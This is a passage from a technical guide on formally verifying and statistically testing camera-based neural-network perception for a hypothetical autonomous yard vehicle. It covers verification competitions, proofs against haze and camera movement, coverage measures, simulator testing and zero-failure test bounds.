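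The developers also have to estimate the probability p_A from samples. If the network returns "person" for all of 688 noisy copies, they can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. If it does so for all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 0.95. The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network, so the vehicle would have to take that vote for every frame. At ten frames a second, 688 copies per frame mean 6,880 runs of the network each second.

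### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year on common problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The previous edition's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), covers 8 teams and 25 sets. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. A deliberately basic entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxations without splitting, produced 544 proofs.

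The table gives the winner's results on the sets closest to camera perception.

| Network and images | Permitted change | Proofs | Counter-examples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million weights, 224 × 224 | From one pixel to every pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two residual networks, 100 classes, 32 × 32 | Small change of every pixel | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector, 52 × 52 | Small change of every pixel | 66 | 0 | 6 |
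| Two small vision transformers, 32 × 32 | One level per pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 levels per pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16, the largest perception network in the competition, shows that a proof is possible even for a network with 138 million weights. But the result covers only 18 questions about one network, designed in 2014. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained unanswered. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the kind of layer, the amount of permitted change and how developers trained the network.

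The proportions in the table do not measure how often networks are stable, because the people who proposed the problems chose which ones to include. For the vision transformers, they removed images where it was easy to find a counterexample or to prove stability.

Another set of figures in the report better indicates how much of a test set developers can prove stable. Kaulen trained six classifiers in ways meant to make proofs easier and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose labels the tool proves stable.

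| Images, permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, with a wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ladner and colleagues present these classifiers as state of the art, yet the best certified accuracy is far below the 99 per cent in the yard vehicle's first requirement. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since independent changes to each pixel are much harder to withstand than a change in the brightness of the whole picture. Changing each pixel by 8 levels can also erase the dimly lit person, so stability against changes of that size is not always desirable. For the first network alone, verification attempts that timed out without a result took 658,000 seconds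 of computing, or more than a week.

Verification is less advanced for object detectors. The YOLOv2 problem replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. A proof on this problem shows that at least one box still reports the same object with sufficient confidence, but it does not rule out that the network also reports objects that do not exist. *LipSSD* (2026) mentions another approach, which bounds how far the reported box of a single object can drift from the correct one, but describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models. It also describes median smoothing, a variant of randomized smoothing that covers both the coordinates and the classes of boxes. *LipSSD* builds Lipschitz-constrained parts into a detector and measures how well it withstands attacks, but does not provide a certificate.

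### Whether to trust the tool

An assessor who accepts a proof also relies on the program that produced it. In the main track of a competition for such programs, the tools gave 180 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, excluding those from one entry with a faulty routine for writing out counterexamples. The winning tool gave one of the 180, on a set of problems that its own developers had proposed and in which they had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find.

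The organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance, so they can tell that a reported proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools, because it contains hardly any images with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its result needs confirmation.

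Some competition entries do not attempt a proof. SobolBox samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The competition still gives them the same points as proofs, so an assessor should check how a tool works before relying on its score.

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An assessor may doubt whether reviewing the code of any such tool is enough. It would be better for tools to write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check, as the organisers eventually want them to. The assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool.

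### Haze, contrast and blur

Weather and optics change many pixels at once, but in a coordinated way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model uniform haze of colour C and density ε as

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze colour remains. The same ε applies to every pixel, so the solver has one unknown instead of thousands. As with brightness, a separate range for each pixel would also allow images in which the dimly lit person has vanished.

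Paterson and colleagues used the solver Marabou on two small networks, 82 and 85 per cent accurate, that read speed limits from 32 by 32 images. For each of 30 images, they used the solver to look for the lowest density at which the label changed. They also looked for it by testing, repeatedly halving the range between a density that left the label unchanged and one that changed it. Testing could have missed a change at some lower density, but the two methods agreed on all 30 images, though Paterson and colleagues do not claim that the methods would always agree.

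The experiment also showed that a network's stability against pixel changes is a poor predictor of its stability against haze. On one image, the second network tolerated three times as large a change per pixel as the first (0.006 against 0.002), but less haze (0.525 against 0.623). On another image, the two networks tolerated the same pixel change, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

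DeepCert also covers contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues demonstrated formal proofs only for haze. They tested their more accurate convolutional networks without proving anything about them. Their formula for contrast is

x′ = (x − 0.5·ε) / (1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1

The formula that divides by 1 − ε equals 0.5 + c·(x − 0.5) with c = 1/(1 − ε), so an engineer can make c the unknown instead of ε and use a solver that handles linear functions. The yard vehicle's set a·x + b is also linear in its two unknowns, a and b. The competition included a small traffic-sign detector with only two free inputs, and four tools settled all 39 questions about it, 11 with proofs and 28 with counterexamples.

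### Camera movement

When a camera turns or moves, each pixel receives light from different parts of the scene, so its brightness can rise and fall several times. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. The paper uses this formula to express each pixel's brightness as a function of the camera's position and angle, and derives a limit L on how fast that brightness changes.

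Here a Lipschitz constant is available from geometry, so a few samples are enough to bound everything between them. If a pixel has brightness 100 at an angle of 0° and 110 at 1°, and cannot change by more than 30 levels per degree, its brightness in between is at most

(100 + 110)/2 + (30/2) × 1 = 120

If a further sample at 0.5° gives 104, the same formula limits the two halves to 109.5 and 114.5. Durand and colleagues repeat this until the limit is tight enough, then pass straight-line bounds for all pixels to a verification tool. They report bounds up to 7 per cent tighter than an earlier method's, with up to 89 per cent less computing time. They also used the method to find weaknesses to changes of viewpoint in networks from the competition and in a runway classifier.

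The calculation assumes that nothing comes into view from behind the object. That assumption fits a traffic sign better than a worker, who hides different parts of the background as the vehicle moves. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for scenes of any shape. The yard vehicle's developers could therefore use it for a camera that vibrates in its mount, but not for driving forward.

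One of the competition's problem sets uses full three-dimensional rooms, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. The movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. At 15 km/h, the yard vehicle covers 0.01 mm in less than three millionths of a second. The problems also let each pixel vary independently within its own range, which ignores the coordination between pixels that made haze manageable.

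When a change to an image can't be written as a formula, researchers sometimes put an image-generating network in front of the perception network. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier has to prove that the perception network's estimate stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs cover a wider variety of images than a brightness formula does, but only images that the generator can produce.

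### Reusing a proof after retraining

Changing a network's weights invalidates any earlier proof, because that proof concerned a different function. Cheng and Yan show how developers can sometimes avoid starting again by reusing the ranges that the original proof established after each layer. For each layer of the retrained network, they check whether all values in the stored range before the layer still end up in the stored range after it. If every layer passes and the last range contains only safe outputs, the old argument holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so several computers can run the checks at the same time.

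The same idea helps developers cover more inputs with an unchanged network. In one example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the proof relies on a neuron in the second layer staying below 12. The developers extend both ranges to 1.1. Interval bounds then allow values up to 12.4, which is too high, but an exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2. The solver needs to examine only the first two layers, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

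Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network uses a camera image to pick the next point to steer towards. In the best case, checking the new problem took 0.16 per cent of the original time.

If the check fails, the developers need a new proof, though the new network may still be safe. Reusing a proof works best after fine-tuning in very small steps. If the yard vehicle's developers add thousands of images of crouching workers and retrain the network from scratch, the values in its layers will probably fall outside the stored ranges. The added images also need their own proofs.

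### What a proof leaves open

Suppose the developers prove the first requirement for all 1,000 of their test images. Each proof covers one photograph at every permitted brightness and contrast. No frame the camera records in the yard will match one of those photographs exactly apart from brightness and contrast, because sensor noise alone makes it different. The vehicle also moves 42 cm between frames at 15 km/h. The proofs therefore cover none of the frames in use, and covering them all would require far more images than is feasible. The proofs are still more informative than 1,000 ordinary tests, because each rules out a failure at any permitted brightness and contrast. But the developers must still infer from a sample how the system will behave on the next image.

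Labeling mistakes also carry over into a proof, so if annotators overlooked a worker, the proof can certify the wrong output, "no person". Developers can reduce this risk by having someone recheck the images, especially those with large certified radii and no reported person.

A proof about brightness does not extend to rain, lens dirt or a low sun, and separate proofs for two changes do not cover both changes occurring together. DeepCert models haze as equally dense across the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant people more than near ones. Measurements are needed to check whether a formula resembles the weather, because a solver cannot determine this.

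The function that the vehicle computes may differ from the one in the proof. Solvers usually treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, but 1 if it subtracts the two large numbers first. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one version of the software that runs the networks, because borderline counterexamples can appear or disappear with such details. They separately categorize outputs that violate a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Some tools, including PyRAT, account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor.

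The difference is larger if developers shrink the network for the vehicle's computer, for example by rounding its weights to 8 bits. They should then verify the rounded network itself, using the same image resizing and compression as in the vehicle. If they can instead show that the outputs of the original and rounded networks never differ by more than a certain amount, they can add that amount to the requirement. In the small example, a difference of up to 0.02 would raise the required 0.65 to 0.67, which the bound of 0.7 still satisfies.

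## Choosing tests that expose failures

A proof of stability covers only variations of images the developers already have. To find where the yard vehicle's network fails on other images, testers need new ones, and random photographs of the yard would mostly show easy cases. Testers can instead combine difficult conditions, alter images in ways that have a predictable effect on the correct output, or use a program to search a simulator for failures. Like targeted tests of ordinary software, these tests help find faults but do not show how often the system fails in normal use.

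### Combining conditions

A network may detect people who crouch and people under floodlights, yet miss someone who crouches under floodlights. Suppose the testers pick four conditions with three values each. All combinations would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 tests. A pairwise suite, in which every value of one condition occurs at least once with every value of each other condition, takes nine:

| Test | Light | Posture | Weather | Clothing |
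|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight | Standing | Dry | Orange |
| 2 | Daylight | Walking | Rain | Grey |
| 3 | Daylight | Crouching | Mist | Black |
| 4 | Low sun | Standing | Rain | Black |
| 5 | Low sun | Walking | Mist | Orange |
| 6 | Low sun | Crouching | Dry | Grey |
| 7 | Floodlights | Standing | Mist | Grey |
| 8 | Floodlights | Walking | Dry | Black |
| 9 | Floodlights | Crouching | Rain | Orange |

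The four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 combinations. Each test covers six of them, so the nine tests cover every combination exactly once.

The suite can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, it includes a worker in orange crouching under floodlights, but not a worker in black doing the same. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests.

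One image per test is also too few for a network. In ordinary code, a pair of values that triggers a fault often triggers it every time. A network might miss 20 per cent of the people who crouch in rain, so a test with one image would pass four times out of five. Testers need 14 independent images of that pair for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss, or 126 images for the whole table. A 20 per cent miss rate in any particular pair would probably show up in those images, but a lower rate could easily go undetected.

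The Bureau of Indian Standards report suggests using combinatorial testing to check existing test data for bias as well. Counting the images for each pair of values shows which pairs are missing.

### Covering the situations

A pairwise suite can only combine conditions that somebody has listed. Situation coverage is the share of listed operating situations that the tests include. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply situation coverage to damaged or disturbed cameras. They list 22 factors in five groups, including misaligned lenses, scratches and electromagnetic interference, and give each factor two or three states. They record which factors tend to occur together and use this to remove implausible combinations.

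The five groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Combining situations across the groups gives

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568

If we ignore the dependencies, the 22 factors have only 1,288 pairs of states. A random test has at least a one-in-nine chance of covering any given pair, so some test always covers at least a ninth of the pairs not yet covered. A program that repeatedly chooses the test covering the most remaining pairs therefore needs at most 61 tests, because 1,288 × (8/9)^61 is less than 1.

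Full situation coverage means that the tests included every situation in the table. It does not account for situations that the experts left out, and the underlying list of factors omits, for example, surface reflections that create ghost objects. The definition of a state can also partly presuppose the result of the test. Shahbeigi and colleagues call a lens scratch "high" if it impairs object detection. Testers could avoid this problem by using the measured width of the scratch. The framework is a proposal with illustrative expert judgements, so it is not yet known how well it finds failures in a real detector.

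### Testing without a correct answer

Unlike the tests so far, a metamorphic test doesn't need anyone to label the image. It checks only a known relation between two outputs. If the network reports a person 12 degrees to the left, it should report them 12 degrees to the right when a tester mirrors the image. If the vehicle drives 1 m straight towards someone standing still, the reported distance should fall by 1 m, within the tolerance. Testers can check both relations on hours of unlabelled video.

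If two outputs violate a relation that holds, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not identify which. Both can still be wrong when they satisfy the relation. For example, a network that overestimates every distance by 3 m passes the driving test, so testers still need some labelled images. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) examines whether metamorphic and labelled tests fail on the same images, since the two kinds of test could produce equal numbers of failures on different images.

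Metamorphic tests can flag more failures than people can examine. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) studies robots that turn images and written instructions into movements. Its metamorphic and rule-based checks flagged 7,899 failures. Two experts examined a sample of 192, each spending about an hour and a half. The researchers took half the sample from each kind of check and tried to include a variety of tasks and models. The sample can therefore be used to list types of failure, but not to estimate how common each type is.

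### Corrupted images

Testers make a corruption test set by adding standard kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, to labelled images at several strengths. The damage should not change the correct answer, so the original labels still apply. The set shows which kinds of damage cause a network to make more errors, and testers should report the error rate for each kind separately. If a network misses 3 per cent of people under noise, 4 per cent under compression and 25 per cent under motion blur, the average of about 11 per cent hides the problem with blur.

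A good test result is less informative if the developers trained the network on the same kind of image damage. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes blurring, changing the contrast and erasing parts of an image as common ways to enlarge a training set. A network trained with one blur filter may pass a test that uses that filter but still fail on the blur from a shaking camera.

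*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare a rain machine's output with real rain instead of relying on the machine's intensity setting. They should compare the intensity, drop size, drop speed and spatial distribution, then check whether recognition deteriorates in the same way as in real rain. Without this comparison, passing a "heavy rain" test shows only that the system coped with that setting of the machine.

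### Neuron coverage

Running a network on a single photograph can execute every line of its code, so executing every line achieves very little as a test. The same lines would run if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, although the network could no longer recognise anybody.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which depends on a network's weights, as an alternative to line coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. On three networks that read handwritten digits, 10,000 test images covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of neurons. The measure can reveal neurons that a large test set never activates, which line coverage cannot.

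High neuron coverage can leave most behaviour untested. The small network in the previous section had two neurons, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2). At x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5 both are positive, so with a threshold of zero this single test gives 100 per cent coverage. But it leaves out every input with x2 greater than x1, where h1 is zero and the network computes a different formula.

Later measures divide each neuron's range into sections, or compare its values with those seen in training. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure called NLC, which tracks how widely neuron values spread and vary together. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though more tests have been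 run. NLC's developers had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, which changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent in the 2026 paper's experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Experiments disagree about whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated the coverage of subsets of test images with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One coverage measure showed no significant correlation with faults for any dataset or network.

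By contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found a significant positive correlation between coverage and the share of failed tests for every network it studied. But it measured coverage only of pathways its method identified as critical, so the result does not support simply counting active neurons. Kim and colleagues mention another measure, Input Domain Coverage, that correlates strongly with fault detection. It counts combinations of features extracted from the images rather than neurons, much as pairwise testing counts combinations of conditions.

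Neuron coverage can also guide a program that generates tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication study, found this less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate the change to an image that pushes the network's output most strongly towards an error. On this evidence, assessors can treat low neuron coverage as a reason to look for missing kinds of input, but they should not accept high coverage as evidence that a network is safe.

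### Searching a simulator

A search program uses the result of each test to choose the next one. It needs a simulator it can control, a score for how close each test came to failure, and a way to tell whether the output is correct. The simulator supplies the correct answer, because the program placed every object in the scene.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests five systems that answer questions about a picture of a car's interior, including two BMW prototypes. The test program describes a scene by features such as the driver's posture, the seat belt, a child seat, luggage and lighting. It starts with random scenes, renders them and scores the system's answers. It favours scenes that produced wrong answers and differ from earlier ones, and creates new scenes by changing single features or combining features of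 two scenes.

A perfect score is 1. An error about a safety-related feature (a seat belt or child) subtracts 0.10, and one about a drink or the driver's emotion subtracts 0.05. The table gives averages per run. "Any error" counts every scene with at least one wrong answer. "Several errors" uses a limit of 0.8, which two safety-related errors are enough to reach.

| System | Scenes, search / random | Any error, search / random | Several errors, search / random |
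|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 607 / 560 | 88.2% / 71.7% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 563 / 538 | 60.0% / 38.2% | 15.2% / 1.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 287 / 200 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| BMW prototype | 490 / 478 | 66.5% / 37.2% | 20.8% / 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 607 / 570 | 61.7% / 30.0% | 14.2% / 2.3% |

For the lighter BMW prototype, the search found about 374 failures per run, while random testing found about 171. The search was most useful for scenes with several errors, which random testing rarely found. But it found few additional kinds of failure in this task. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped similar failures for this prototype, the search covered 97.5 per cent of the groups and random testing covered 95.4 per cent.

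The 61.7 per cent figure depends on how hard the program searched, and the 30.0 per cent figure on how the testers set up the random scenes, so neither is the prototype's failure rate in use. Similarly, if a search finds no failures, the testers know only that this program found none with its features, score and time limit. The search could easily miss a failure in an unlisted condition, or one surrounded by scenes with perfect scores.

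To check the simulator, the researchers recreated 53 simulated scenes in a real car with three people, real objects and a doll for the baby. Three independent judges accepted all 53 as matching. The lighter prototype then answered questions about 12 features in the simulated and real versions of each scene. For 89 per cent of the features compared, its answers were either right in both versions or wrong in both.

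This figure does not show how many failures recurred in reality, because the 53 scenes included both passed and failed tests, and most answers may have been correct in both versions. If 60 of the 636 answers were wrong in simulation, all 60 were right in the real car, and the other answers agreed, the agreement rate would still be over 90 per cent. Testers need to count the simulated failures separately to find out whether they recur. Disagreements were concentrated in scenes with luggage in the back or a belted driver in a black shirt, so an error about a black belt on a black shirt may come from the rendering.

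### When simulation and reality disagree

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving tests in simulation and reality and counted the failures separately. They used a small vehicle on an indoor track and a simulated copy of both. One driving system was a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed, trained on about 180,000 real images from the first room. The other detected obstacles from laser measurements with a conventional clustering method, then planned a route around them. A run failed if the vehicle left the lane or hit an obstacle.

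Both systems passed every run on an easy layout. The table shows the failures on a harder layout and in an unfamiliar room. In the mixed tests, the real vehicle drove while software inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data.

| System and track | Real | Simulated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
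| Laser-based system, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Laser-based system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted failures of the neural network on the harder layout that did not occur in reality, and it missed failures in the unfamiliar room that occurred every time. To find out why the laser-based system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both settings, so the failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The tests used few runs and one small vehicle, but the reversals are too consistent to dismiss as chance.

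Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the two kinds of mismatch between simulated and real test results false alarms and false confidence. They reviewed 235 studies and warn that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that its test results agree with real ones. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

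Simulated failures that do not recur in reality waste developers' time, but simulated passes that would fail in reality undermine the safety argument. Suppose the yard vehicle's developers recreate 100 simulated failures and 100 simulated passes in physical tests with a dummy, and find that 60 of the failures recur and 4 of the passes fail. The 60 confirmed failures are genuine, however crude the simulator. But if about 4 per cent of simulated passes are wrong, even a million of them cannot support a target of one miss in ten million. The developers would have to improve the simulator and repeat the comparison, limit their claim to conditions where the results agree, or use the simulator only to find failures.

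A less demanding comparison checks only whether perception deteriorates under the same conditions in simulation and in reality. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes 9,726 simulated scenarios in one set of experiments and 1,056 in another, with a limited number of tests on a real vehicle. Perception deteriorated in the real tests as the researchers expected from the simulations. This supports using the simulator to find conditions that degrade perception, but not relying on its result for each scenario.

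Some engineers have also reported good experiences with search tools. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), all eight participants rated one such tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and participants said the failures matched those of real robots. But the study kept the performance data confidential, and participants complained that real obstacles are rarely as uniform as the simulator's cubes and cylinders.

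A simulator may suit one test and not another. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered some simulators adequate for testing route planning but unsuitable for perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. The Bureau of Indian Standards report lists four things to assess before using a simulator to approve an AI system: whether it suits the test, whether it can reveal the relevant faults, whether its software is correct, and how accurately its results reproduce real data. If the yard vehicle never worked at night, testers would not need to validate the simulated camera in the dark.

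Even when a perception system gives matching outputs for a real image and an artificial one, it may be relying on different parts of each. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real road images with artificial counterparts from ten image generators. For each image, an optimisation program searched for a small change that would shift the system's output by a set amount. The pixels it changed indicate which parts of the image the output depends on. Across three perception systems, agreement between the outputs was at best a weak and inconsistent guide to whether these parts matched.

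The yard vehicle's network might, for example, recognise simulated workers by unnaturally sharp outlines and real ones by their orange vests. Its outputs for simulated and real scenes would agree until a real worker wore grey. Safaei and colleagues warn that their method of locating the evidence a network uses is noisy, and they limit their conclusions to one set of road scenes. Developers can use such a comparison to look for problems, but it does not certify a simulator.

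### From a failure to a retest

Suppose a search finds that the network misses a worker crouching under floodlights in black. The developers could proceed as follows:

1. They recreate the scene in the yard to confirm that the failure is not an artefact of the simulator.
2. They change one condition at a time to find out how far the problem extends. The network might also miss workers in grey, but detect anyone who stands up.
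3. They divide the class "crouching worker" by lighting and clothing, since its members can no longer count as equivalent.
4. They collect new images of the weak class and use different people and days for training and testing. Otherwise, near-copies of the training images could end up in the test.
5. They retrain the network, repeat the entire test suite and run a new search.

It may seem enough to repeat only the tests that failed. But as the Bureau of Indian Standards report warns, data added to reduce one risk can affect measures against others. Suppose the original network missed people in 120 of 10,000 test images, 40 of them in the weak class. The retrained network gives these results:

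| Test images | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the weak class | 40 | 4 |
| Other earlier failures | 80 | 70 |
| Images that passed before | 0 | 46 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

A retest of only the 40 repaired cases would show 90 per cent success, but the full suite shows that the network misses as many people as before. The developers also have to check where the 46 new misses occur. If the newly missed people are all close to the vehicle, the retrained network may be more dangerous.

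Repairs may not carry over to other kinds of failure either. Yang and colleagues retrained networks on failures found by gradient-based methods, which did not repair the failures found by coverage-guided methods. The new search in step 5 is therefore necessary even if the network passes the whole old suite.

Once the vehicle is in use, developers should add scenarios from incidents to the suite. However, each time they change the network in response to a test, they fit it a little more closely to that suite. For a final check, they need images they have not used to train the network or to choose between versions of it.

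## Estimating the failure rate from random tests

To estimate how often the system fails in use, testers have to draw encounters at random, with each kind as common in the test as it is in the yard, instead of searching for difficult ones. The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input occurring in use.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, use the profile to define a network's error rate. If O(x) is the probability that x is the next input, N(x) the network's output and f(x) the correct answer, then

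error rate = the sum of O(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x)

They equate this with a measure in IEC 61508, the probability that a safety function fails on a random demand. For the yard vehicle, each demand is a whole encounter.

Random tests estimate this sum without assuming anything about how the network behaves between tested inputs. If one encounter in ten million leads to a miss, each random draw has a one in ten million chance of being such an encounter, whether the failures lie close together or are scattered among images that look identical. But the tester only learns how often failures occur, not whether any particular untested encounter will lead to one. The invented figures below show how much information an average can leave out.

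| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Misses per encounter | Contribution to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 10^-8 | 0.9 × 10^-8 |
| Floodlights, person upright | 9.9% | 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
| Floodlights, person crouching | 0.1% | 5 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-8 |
| All | 100% | | 6.9 × 10^-8 |

This network meets the target failure rate of 10^-7, but it misses one in 20,000 workers who crouch under floodlights. Their risk per encounter is 5,000 times that of people in daylight.

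### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the network misses a proportion p of encounters. The probability that it passes n independent encounters without a miss is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n so that a network with an unacceptable p would pass at most one time in twenty. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/p

For p = 10^-7, the testers need 3 × 10^7 encounters without a miss. At ten encounters an hour, one vehicle would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years of running day and night.

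A network has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the target, missing one encounter in ten million, would on average miss three during the test. A network with a third of that error rate would pass only 37 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74 per cent of the time.

If the testers observe one miss, they set the probability of at most one miss to 0.05 and solve e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, which gives np = 4.74. The table continues the calculation for a limit of 10^-7.

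| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Continuous running by one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 340 years |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10^7 | 540 years |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^7 | 720 years |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10^7 | 880 years |

Testers must decide before they start how many misses to allow. Suppose they plan to allow none, see one, and then extend the test to 4.7 × 10^7 encounters. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to almost 8 per cent.

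### Very low failure rates

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained why such tests cannot support the strictest targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so a single unit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Ten thousand units running in parallel would still need 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Butler and Finelli would class the yard vehicle's much less strict limit of 10^-6 failures an hour as "moderate reliability", but even that limit takes many hours of testing to verify.

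Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly the rate fell as programmers removed earlier faults. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight target. Even if the trend continued, which is a generous assumption, finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

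Testing can take much less time than real use if a system receives inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it against the flight target in 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli dismissed this case because real-time systems usually receive many inputs a second. But the yard vehicle meets only ten people an hour. If an encounter lasts ten seconds, 100 computers could replay 3 × 10^7 recorded encounters in five weeks.

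The developers would still have to record the encounters. A large operator could collect enough in nine months by mounting cameras on 1,000 human-driven trucks, each working 4,000 hours a year, without relying on the network for anyone's safety. But the trucks would work in many different yards, and a human driver may brake or steer differently from the automated vehicle, which changes what the camera records.

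Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same bound to the distance cars drive. They calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the average rate. Less serious crashes happen more often, so counting them gives results sooner, but researchers must then infer the number of deaths from them.

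### What the count assumes

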